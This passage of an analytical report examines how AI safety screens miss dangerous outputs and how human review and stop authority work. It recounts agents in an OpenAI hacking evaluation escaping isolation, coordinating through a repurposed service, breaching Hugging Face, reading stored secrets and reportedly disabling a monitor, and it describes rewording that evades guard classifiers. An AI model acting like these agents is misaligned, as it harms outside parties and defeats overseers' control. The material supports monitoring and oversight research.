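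Reading the model's activations didn't help. Two probes and a third activation-based monitor caught 21% to 24% of the 344 answered indirect requests. Karne argues that this is because the model and its monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne left the text of these requests unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that separates blunt wording from indirect wording. The share the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. The experiment tested only one intervention on one guard, but its result fits the others.

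The threshold also makes a large difference. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rate in the running example, each of the four guards missed between 298 and all 344 of the newly answered requests. With thresholds set for a 10% rate, WildGuard missed 39 and Llama Guard 3 missed 272. But a 10% false positive rate would mean a million false flags a day.

### Why a second monitor helped so little

Karne also tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, flagging a request if either monitor did. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single guard. However, the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116 requests when it flagged harmless prompts at that same rate.

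When Karne tightened the thresholds so that each pair flagged 1% of harmless prompts in total, no pair beat the best single guard. The best one missed 163 requests. When Karne averaged each pair's two scores instead, one pair beat the single guard, with 133 misses. All seven monitors together missed 184.

Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were unrelated. The best pair left 163 requests unflagged, compared with 153 for a single guard. With unrelated misses it would have left 149, which is hardly better than the single guard. Most of the loss came from the stricter thresholds that a pair needs to share one limit on false positives.

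### Retraining, and what it costs

Training helped more. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on others, resetting the threshold each time so that the model flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The last column below covers harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

| Added training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged |
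|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

In the third version, the guard's training data included indirect wording only in harmful requests, so the guard apparently learned to classify indirect wording as dangerous. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of those false positives and kept recall at 89%.

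False positives on prompts containing alarming words remained a problem. If such prompts made up 1% of the running example's traffic, a rate of 9.4% would mean 9,400 false flags a day from them alone, compared with 400 before retraining. That increase would be noticeable to a company selling a coding assistant. The last version halves these false flags but catches fewer requests reworded to persuade.

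A common way to reduce false positives is to train on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. When Karne added 1,350 of these to the fourth version, average recall on 24 unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 55% to 44%, its level before any retraining.

The study has one author, and it tested open models on single English requests. The monitors never saw the replies, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic also screen their models' replies, so they could still flag a harmful answer to a mildly worded request. The model that did the rewording refused 29 requests, mostly biological ones, so the study provides the least evidence on some of the gravest harms. The verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests, so Karne had to use a majority vote over three runs.

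The exact miss rates therefore may not carry over to a commercial screen. But a second open model, Qwen3-32B, gave similar results, with the best guard missing 195 of 470 newly answered requests. Any company can run the same check by collecting the requests its own model answers and measuring its screen's recall on them. This takes a few thousand replies and an automated judge.

### What a clean random sample can rule out

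A more direct way to count misses is to have people read a random sample of what the screen let through. If a share p of the unflagged exchanges is dangerous, the chance that a sample of n contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If p is the true share of exchanges that are dangerous, the chance that reviewers find none in n exchanges falls to 5% when np is about 3. Reviewers who find none can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

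Suppose reviewers read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find no dangerous ones. The upper limit on the miss rate is then 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 misses a day across 10 million exchanges. The true number is about nine. A sample of 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of including any of those nine, so reviewers would almost certainly find none.

| Unflagged exchanges read, none dangerous | Misses per day still possible | Lowest recall still possible |
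|---|---|---|
| 2,399 | 12,500 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 75% |

The first row is elusion, a measure lawyers use when they search large collections of documents for evidence. It is the share of relevant documents among those nobody reviewed. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that a sample of 2,399 estimates elusion to within two percentage points, and that this led to an "odd fixation" on the number. In the running example, two percentage points of traffic would be 200,000 exchanges a day.

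The last row is impractical for human reviewers. The company can spare about 660 reviews a day, so reading a million exchanges would take more than four years.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of labels needed to measure recall from a random sample of all traffic is proportional to

R × (1 − R) / (w² × base rate)

where R is recall and w is the precision wanted. Measuring the running example's 91% recall to within five points, with 95% confidence, would take about 12 million labelled exchanges.

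Part of that work is unnecessary because reviewers already read everything the screen flags. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) explains that recall depends on the number of relevant items in both the retrieved and the unretrieved parts of a collection, and that each part can be sampled separately. Here the reviewers' reading gives a full count for the flagged part, so the uncertainty comes from the unflagged part, where dangerous exchanges are rarest.

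A company's statement that it "found no misses" is therefore worth little by itself. The two questions that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for medical studies reporting no side effects also apply here: how thoroughly did anyone look, and how many cases did they examine?

### Sampling where misses are more likely

Reviewers can find more misses by reading more of the exchanges that came close to a flag. They then have to correct for the uneven sampling. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, describes the standard correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

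estimated misses = sum of 1/π over the dangerous exchanges found

π is the chance that a given exchange entered the sample. If reviewers read one exchange in 100 from some group, each miss they find there counts as 100.

In the running example, the unflagged traffic divides naturally into three groups. The second check has cleared about 9,800 exchanges a day that the first classifier flagged. Another 35,000 or so scored just below the first threshold, and the remaining 9,955,000 scored lower still. Suppose four of the six misses from the first stage fall in the middle group and two in the last, and that the company spends its 20,000 spare reviews a month as follows:

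| Group | Exchanges per day | Misses per day | Reviews per month | Misses found per month, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the second check | 9,800 | 2.7 | 9,000 | 2.5 |
| Just below the first threshold | 35,000 | 4 | 9,000 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 9,955,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.0004 |

Reviewers find about 3.5 misses a month. With a plain random sample of the same size, they would find 0.017 a month, or one every five years. Even a few misses are valuable because engineers can study them and use them as training examples.

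The estimate of the total is much less reliable. After the correction, a miss found in the first group stands for about one miss a day, one in the second for about four, and one in the third for about 5,000. In most months reviewers will find nothing in the third group and estimate a total of about seven misses a day. That is close to the true total only because the example puts two misses in the third group. If that group contained 500 misses a day, reviewers would still have a 90% chance of finding none.

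If reviewers find no misses in a sample of 2,000 from the third group, the rule of three implies that there could still be up to about 15,000 misses a day. Using all 20,000 reviews on a random sample, and again finding none, would have lowered that limit to about 1,500. Sampling near the threshold is therefore better for finding misses but worse for limiting how many there could be.

Some misses have very low scores. In Karne's tests, 272 of the 344 newly answered requests scored below the top 10% of harmless prompts on Llama Guard 3. In the running example, a reviewer working down from the threshold would have to read a million exchanges before reaching the first of these 272. WildGuard ranked most of the same requests much higher, so the weakness depends on the classifier.

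One remedy is to choose the sample using a signal other than the screen's score. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trained probes to predict when a safety classifier is wrong. In all 12 comparisons, a probe using internal activations caught more of the unsafe items the classifier missed than a probe using only the classifier's confidence, by 9 to 49 percentage points.

Another approach is to adjust the sample as labels come in. Marchant and Rubinstein's method does this in batches, using the labels from each batch to update its estimate of where the positives are. It matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven tests. But any such method has to give every exchange that might be dangerous some chance of selection. If it never samples the exchanges with the lowest scores, reweighting can't recover the misses among them.

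Leipus reached a similar conclusion from simulations for a master's thesis. Targeted sampling greatly reduced random error, but it could add substantial bias when the classifier's error rates or thresholds were poorly matched to the true base rate. It seems prudent to keep part of the sample fully random, even though that part will almost always contain no dangerous outputs.

A language model can read a much larger random sample than people can. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, does this to count crashes involving pregnant women. A simple text search flags a fraction of a percent of the reports. The researchers ask eight detailed questions about every flagged report, with people checking the answers, and one question about each report in a large random sample of the rest. They then add the two counts.

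If the company in the running example had a second model read a million unflagged exchanges at the usual false positive rate of 0.1%, people would have to check about 1,000 flags to find at most one miss on average. Finding eight or nine misses would take about 10 million machine readings and 10,000 human reviews, which is 15 days of spare capacity. This is feasible but would find only misses the second model can recognize.

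### Planted test cases

Planted cases avoid the problem of rarity, because the company knows how many there are. Experts write dangerous exchanges, and the company inserts them into the traffic and counts how many the screen flags. If reviewers don't know which cases are planted, the test covers the reviewers as well.

Measuring a screen's recall takes fairly few known positives. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 are enough to measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. It adds that when violations are rare, finding 100 real ones may be the harder problem.

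Invented cases are easier to obtain, but they measure recall only on similar cases. Llama Guard 3's recall on Karne's requests would be 94% or 15%, depending on which wording the testers planted. The company should therefore plant several kinds of case and report recall for each kind.

Developers can't work out how many dangerous outputs a screen misses from its recall on planted cases unless they know how common each type of case is in real traffic. Suppose recall is 95% on blunt requests and 30% on indirect ones. Overall recall is 88.5% if a tenth of real dangerous requests are indirect, but 56% if 60% are. Planted cases also become less useful once engineers have tuned the screen to catch them, so some should stay hidden from the team that builds it.

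Planted cases can test parts of the traffic that sampling can't reach. If the company worries about dangerous exchanges with very low scores, it can write some and see how the screen handles them, without first reading millions of ordinary conversations.

### Counting misses with two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of a second catch carries a mark. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many cases are missing from two overlapping lists. If the lists contain N₁ and N₂ cases and share n₁₂, the estimated total is

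N = N₁ × N₂ / n₁₂

Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, tested this on deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 on both lists, so together they contained 214 deaths. The formula gives a total of 246, which implies that about 32 were missing from both. Two further registers of compensation claims contained 32 deaths that were on neither list.

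The perfect match was partly luck. The 95% confidence interval ran from 216 to 279, another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265, and some deaths may be missing from all four registers. Still, the method gave a close estimate from only two incomplete lists.

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives a shorter formula for the number missing from both lists:

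missed by both = (only on the first list × only on the second list) / on both lists

Suppose the company in the running example runs a second detector with 80% recall on all traffic, and reviewers check everything that either detector flags. If the second detector's misses are unrelated to the first's, both will flag 72 dangerous exchanges a day, the first alone will flag another 18, and the second alone another 8. The formula gives 18 × 8 / 72 = 2 exchanges missed by both, which is the correct number.

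The condition that the misses be unrelated is hard to meet. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, the method underestimates the total when a case on one list is more likely to also be on the other. Two AI monitors are likely to have this problem, because a disguise that lowers one monitor's score will often lower the other's.

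Data in Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, show how large the error can be. Yang ran several checks on 560 agent actions labeled as ones a screen should block. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang didn't use capture–recapture, but the counts let us compare the formula's estimate with the true number.

| Pair | Missed by the first | Missed by the second | Actually missed by both | Capture–recapture estimate |
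|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 59 | 59 | 29 | 2 |
| Text patterns and one judge | 75 | 59 | 7 | 8 |

For the two judges, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 15. Each judge missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were unrelated, both judges would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2%. A company using the formula would conclude that the pair caught 99.6% of dangerous actions, when the pair caught 94.8%.

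The usual confidence interval wouldn't have revealed the problem. For these counts, its upper limit is only about five, because it covers random error and assumes that the misses are unrelated. More traffic would narrow the interval without correcting the error caused by that assumption.

Adding a third judge from the same company only reduced the shared misses from 29 to 26. Judges from different companies also tended to miss the same actions. In one such pair, one judge often asked for human review instead of giving a verdict. The pair had only six shared misses when Yang counted those requests as catches, but 31 otherwise.

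The text patterns and the judge gave nearly the right answer, presumably because they work so differently. That result may not hold elsewhere. Yang found no correlation between their misses but couldn't establish that the misses were independent. The developers had also tuned the patterns on some of the test actions, and the patterns missed 46 of 87 in a collection from another source. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks, but an attacker who knew about both could look for an action that both would miss.

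Some shared misses are probably unavoidable because some cases are hard for every detector. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on the method.

A third detector allows a partial check for dependence. Another precaution is to merge similar sources into one list, as the Bohol study did with two closely linked sets of official death records. An AI company could merge the flags from all its language-model judges and compare that list with the flags from a rule based on network logs or permissions.

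The surest way to get independence is to make one of the lists a simple random sample. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) shows that the other list can then be as unrepresentative as it likes. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives the estimate as

total = found by both + found only by the existing system + found only by the sample / ψ

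where ψ is the share of all items in the sample. But if the sample is 10,000 of a day's 10 million exchanges, a single dangerous exchange that only the sample finds adds 1,000 to the total. Random sampling removes the bias and brings back the problem of rarity.

For rare dangerous outputs, a capture–recapture estimate from two automated detectors is best treated as a probable minimum. If the estimate is 50 misses a day, the company knows its screen has a serious problem. An estimate of two offers little reassurance, because the true number could be higher.

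### Red-team results

A successful red-team attack proves that the screen can miss a dangerous output. But testers choose their requests in order to succeed, so the number of successful attacks, as in Anthropic's bounty programme, shows neither how often real users get the same result nor what share of dangerous outputs the screen misses.

The success rate also depends on the attack method. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that the same guard let through 3% of harmful requests under one automated attack and 19% under another that used a thirtieth of the search effort.

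When a red team fails to get dangerous outputs past the screen, the result is even harder to interpret. The screen might be strong, or the testers might have had too little time or skill. It helps if the company reports how much effort the testers spent and what they knew about the screen, but no amount of testing can show the most that a better attacker could do.

When an attack succeeds, a company can search its past traffic for similar exchanges. If it finds 40 from the previous month, those are real misses that it can count. It can also turn the attack into a new kind of planted case and check whether a fix works on variations of it.

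### User reports and later incidents

Unsolicited reports are a useful source on accidental damage, because a customer whose agent deleted a database will probably complain. But someone who got help with a weapon has good reason to keep quiet, so a lack of reports provides almost no evidence about deliberate misuse.

Even where people report problems, the number of reports depends on how many of them notice the problem, care about it and know where to report it. Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem, and their guidance advises companies not to calculate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For effects that never appeared in trials, the guidance recommends using the rule of three to set an upper limit on their frequency. This can overstate how common an effect is, but that is safer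 than understating it.

Later incidents are the strongest evidence that a particular output was dangerous, but they are also the slowest to arrive and the least complete. Most dangerous answers probably never lead to an attack, and when one does, investigators may not discover that the attacker used an AI system. Even if they do, the company can trace the exchange only if it still has the text. The number of dangerous outputs is therefore at least the number of known incidents, and perhaps much higher.

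An incident can also follow an exchange that the screen flagged, so the company should check the log for a flag before retraining a classifier. If there was one, the failure lay with the people who received it or with the rules for what they could do about it.

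## Human review and the power to stop a system

Once a flag reaches a person, someone has to judge how urgent it is, examine the evidence and decide what to do before any harm occurs. If the flag concerns an AI agent that is still running, someone also needs the authority and the tools to stop it.

### From flag to decision

Reviewers should take the most urgent flags first. The score is a poor guide to urgency because it indicates how likely an item is to be dangerous, not how soon harm might follow. A 40% chance that a user is planning an attack tomorrow deserves attention before a 90% chance that another user received dangerous chemistry advice last week.

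To review a conversation properly, a person needs the surrounding messages, the account's earlier flags and the results of earlier reviews. To review an agent, they need its task, its permissions and a log that the agent can't edit. It may be wise to hide the score until the reviewer has formed a first opinion, because a reviewer who sees a low score may dismiss an item that contains a sign requiring escalation.

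OpenAI automates much of this preparation for its own agents, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several automated layers that come before the human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that an investigative agent reads the transcripts of flagged activity, checks the purpose of the evaluation and reconstructs the sequence of events. Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that for sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. Automation saves time, but a mistake in the reconstruction could mislead the responder, so the responder should be able to open the original records.

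Stopping an agent should take less authority than restarting it, because a pause is easier to reverse than the damage an agent might do. Any on-call responder could pause a run, while resuming it could require approval from someone senior outside the team that launched it. A pause delays that team's work, so the team has a reason to call the flag harmless.

The time limit and the fallback depend on the kind of danger. A company might use rules like these:

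| Flag | Time limit | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help that a user has already received | Same day | Trained reviewer | Restrict the account's access to the subject |
| Threat of violence that may be imminent | Minutes | Senior reviewer | Page a second person, then a manager |
| Agent acting outside its permissions | 30 minutes | Any responder on call | Pause the agent automatically |

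Threats of violence have no safe automatic fallback. Suspending the account doesn't protect the intended victim, so the company has to keep paging people until someone answers.

Automatically pausing an agent when a page goes unanswered is a precaution that causes little disruption. If the person on call misses one page in 20 and there are ten pages a month, an automatic pause would occur about once every two months, even with no backup. A backup who independently misses one page in 20 would reduce unanswered pages to one in 400, but the same phone outage could affect both people, so a backup alone isn't enough.

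### How much work the flags create

In the running example, reviewers receive about 341 exchanges a day, which take 57 hours to review at ten minutes each. If each person can read carefully for six hours a day, the company needs nine or ten reviewers on duty every day, including weekends, which requires about 13 full-time staff. Without the second automated check, reviewing the first classifier's 10,090 flags would take about 1,680 hours a day.

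Reviewing flags quickly takes more staff than the total hours of work would require. Spread over 24 hours, the work would keep 2.4 people busy on average. If flags arrive at random and reviews vary in length but average ten minutes, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about ten minutes with three reviewers on duty and under two minutes with four. Keeping four on duty around the clock means paying for 96 hours to cover 57 hours of work. Cutting the idle hours will make urgent cases wait longer.

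More precise classifiers reduce the work of human reviewers. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images, including new images that aren't in any database of known material. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in the company's early internal tests, the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive images as the existing system. The images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

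Those two results are equivalent, because if reviewers find the same number of abusive images in 52% as many reviews, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or 1.9. The same improvement in the running example would cut daily reviews from 341 to 177 and review time from 57 hours to about 30. Precision would rise from 27% to 51%, and false flags would fall from 250 to 86.

Almost all the images that reviewers would no longer see are harmless, so they would still see about as many abusive ones. OpenAI's figures show that the new classifier finds as many abusive images as OpenAI's earlier system, but they don't show how many both systems miss.

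### Why reviewers miss rare dangers

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognize every dangerous exchange they read. Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts this result and lists later studies that found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

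Trained people also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though some of the targets may have been hard to see however often they appeared.

Reviewers' miss rate depends on how common dangerous items are in the review queue, not in all traffic. The second automated check therefore also helps reviewers, because it raises the dangerous share of their queue from 0.9% to about 30%. The mandatory sign lowers that only to 27%. Wolfe and colleagues measured a 30% miss rate when the share was close to 0.9%. If reviewers missed 7% of the 91 dangerous exchanges they receive each day, they would wrongly dismiss about six. At a 30% miss rate they would dismiss 27, and the whole screen, including its reviewers, would catch only 64% of dangerous exchanges.

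This is another reason to keep the list of mandatory signs short. In the earlier example, the 14 signs that would fill the review budget would also lower the dangerous share of the queue to about 10%. At that level or below, miss rates in untrained people can reach 40% or more.

The laboratory figures may not apply to reading conversations. A person who spends ten minutes on an exchange has more chance to notice a danger than someone who glances at an image, but their attention also has more time to drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled earlier experiments to study a different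 explanation, that people change how much evidence they require before reporting a target. Shorter shifts should help if attention is the main cause, but reviewers who have come to require too much evidence need regular examples of real danger.

### Planted cases for reviewers

Airports try to keep screeners alert with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then displays a notice that it was a test. This gives screeners feedback on a target they might otherwise not see for months.

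Laboratory evidence gives this practice some support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven experimental changes, including making people search more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that improved detection of rare targets was adding short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests a related remedy and describes the effect as generally hard to reduce.

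Rewards may also help reviewers catch rare dangerous outputs. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, although a target's frequency still influenced them more than its reward. An AI company could reward reviewers for catching planted cases rather than for the number of flags they close.

Planted cases would be most useful in the audit of exchanges that the screen let through. In the earlier example, reviewers read 9,000 exchanges a month that the second check had cleared, and only two or three of them were dangerous. Adding 150 planted cases would take 25 hours a month. If reviewers missed 15 of the planted cases, the company could estimate their miss rate at 10%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 16%, and use that rate to correct its count of dangerous exchanges that the screen let through.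 Dangerous cases would still make up less than 2% of the queue, so planting them would help more with measuring reviewers' misses than with reducing them.

The company has to make sure a planted case never leads to a real ban or a call to the police. It should also send planted alerts to the staff who can stop agents, and measure how long they take to stop one.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to answer alerts more slowly, or to ignore them, after many have turned out to be false. If one alert in 20 is real, a responder who dismisses every alert is right 95% of the time and may never hear about the real ones, so experience can make ignoring alerts seem sensible.

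Automated auditors can make this worse even when they detect nearly everything. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a good result. It reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. That is better than the 27% in the running example, but it would fall if cheating were rarer than in the study.

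These figures show how many false alarms people would receive, but not how they would respond. There is little direct evidence on that for people who review AI outputs, as there was for security officers when Axelsson wrote. A company can easily gather its own evidence by tracking how long responders take to open an alert and how often they dismiss one without looking at the records.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

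A human response can also fail even when people notice the alert and understand much of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, an internal test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review it uses in its products.

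OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, records several warnings:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Training and evaluation continued |
| June 27 | An alert about network scanning | Traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
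| July 5 | An alert after an internal software service failed | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |

The service that failed supplied agents with software packages, and the agents had turned it into a message board. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. By July 8 agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, looking for solutions to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20.

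Responders investigated the June 27 alert and found that the evaluation was using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems, so alarm fatigue doesn't seem to have been the problem. Yet OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident were unaware of the board's existence or importance. Mandatory escalation of the finding to those leaders might have helped even if nobody had stopped the run.

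OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff gave their advice. The staff may have regarded hacking as normal in a hacking test, but that is a guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticizes the report for including essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees.

The independent investigation doesn't settle the question either. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI to understand how the models had behaved. In a separate summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI defined the incident as running from July 7 to July 13, which excludes both the June 27 decision and the July 5 response.

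### Would a mandatory stop have changed the outcome?

A rule requiring OpenAI staff to stop any run in which agents got around their isolation would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, and again on June 27, two weeks before it.

Stopping one run on June 27 would probably not have been enough. Other runs used the same service, and the main model behind the intrusion had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI also found that serious unauthorized communication between agents had become more common over one of the training runs that contributed to this model. A stop in late May might have done more good than one in June, because it could have interrupted training before the model practised this behaviour further.

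The events of early July are the best evidence of what a temporary stop would have achieved. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed evaluations two days later. The agents were back on the internet within about a day, through a weakness nobody knew about. A mandatory stop would have needed an equally strict rule for restarting. Staff could have kept the evaluations off until they removed the shared service or cut off all outside connections. OpenAI took both steps after July 20, so they were feasible. With that condition, a stop on June 27 or July 5 would very likely have prevented this intrusion.

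A faster stop would also have limited the damage on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 the agents began reading stored passwords and other secrets, 956 in all, and by 15:59 they controlled one of the machines running their isolated environment. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. If they had followed OpenAI's current 30-minute rule for severe alerts, they would have stopped it about two hours before the agents began reading the secrets. This would have protected OpenAI's own systems, but the intrusion at Hugging Face was already over.

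A reasonable argument against a mandatory stop is that the staff on call in June did not know which alerts would precede an intrusion, as everyone does now. OpenAI is slightly inconsistent about how much to allow for hindsight. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

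It is also unclear how many similar alerts led to nothing. A test of hacking ability naturally produces network scans and attempted break-ins, and a rule that stopped a run for each of them might make testing impossible. But by the end of the June 27 investigation, responders had more than an unexplained scan to go on, because they knew that agents were using a service for purposes OpenAI had never approved. A rule limited to confirmed breaches would cause far fewer stops, although it is also unknown how many of the stopped runs would have ended harmlessly.

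The cost of stopping matters too. OpenAI needs these evaluations to decide which safeguards a model requires, and it says its later pauses caused significant cost and delay. Under the cost rule described earlier, if a stop costs a hypothetical $50,000 and an intrusion $5 million, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of an intrusion exceeds about 1%. The company could then accept 99 unnecessary stops for each intrusion prevented. If a stop costs $500,000, the cut-off rises to about 9%, and the company could accept only ten. It therefore helps to be able to stop one group of agents without shutting down everything else, because a cheaper stop is worthwhile at a lower chance of intrusion.

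A mandatory stop seems justified for a confirmed breach of isolation by agents that are good at hacking. For an unexplained network scan, a rule requiring immediate investigation and a report to a named senior person would be more proportionate.

### Would OpenAI's production checks have caught it?

OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The reviewer is a second model that checks certain actions before they happen, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. Checking beforehand is more useful than sending an alert afterwards, because it doesn't depend on a responder deciding to stop the run.

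OpenAI made this finding itself, using a selection of runs it already knew were dangerous. A fair test would also count the harmless actions that the reviewer would have blocked, especially in an evaluation that asks models to attack software. A company can still monitor the evaluation when blocking actions would spoil the measurement.

### What OpenAI changed

Under the technical report's plan of action, OpenAI is extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to all work in which models use tools. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the responders can end the experiment. The company is also defining which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Defining who has this authority addresses the weakness exposed in early July.

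When OpenAI published the plan, it was still building tools to halt groups of evaluations and to end a run if nobody answered a page. By the end of October, the system could automatically stop affected work in critical cases before an investigation, according to *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина.

OpenAI also replayed the agents' recorded activity through its new monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to improve the monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, so the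 replay may overstate how well they would detect something new. An early alert would have helped only if the responders had acted on it, which they did not do on June 27.

A real incident in September is better evidence. During training, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until October 1. The response was much faster than in July, and the company stopped a broad range of work while it strengthened its safeguards. But this is a single case, and an agent can do harm before a person begins reviewing the alert, which here took up to 18 minutes.

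The monitors can also fail. Analysts from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, tested OpenAI's security systems for three weeks and found several weaknesses, according to РБК-Украина. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reported in October that agents had switched off an internal monitor. A company should therefore treat a loss of monitoring data as an alarm and pause the agent until the data returns.

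OpenAI has since given outsiders a larger role. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose access will include its monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused. This restriction could matter in a case like the one on June 27, where the logs record what the agents did but only the staff can explain why they let the run continue.

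## Reporting outside the company

Reviewers can ban an account based on what they have read. To justify referring a user to an outside body such as the police, they also have to judge what the user might do offline. OpenAI's threshold for a referral is an imminent and credible risk to others, which is well above its threshold for a ban.

### What a wrongful referral costs

Unlike a mistaken ban, which can be reversed on appeal, a mistaken police visit can't be undone. Officers may arrive at the home of someone who was writing fiction or venting after a bad day. Van Dort warns in the law journal article *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the visit itself can startle people and escalate into serious harm.

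The person reported also loses privacy. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, compares a chatbot conversation to a private message because normally only the user and the provider can see it. OpenAI already scans conversations automatically, but a referral also gives the text to people who can search a home or make an arrest.

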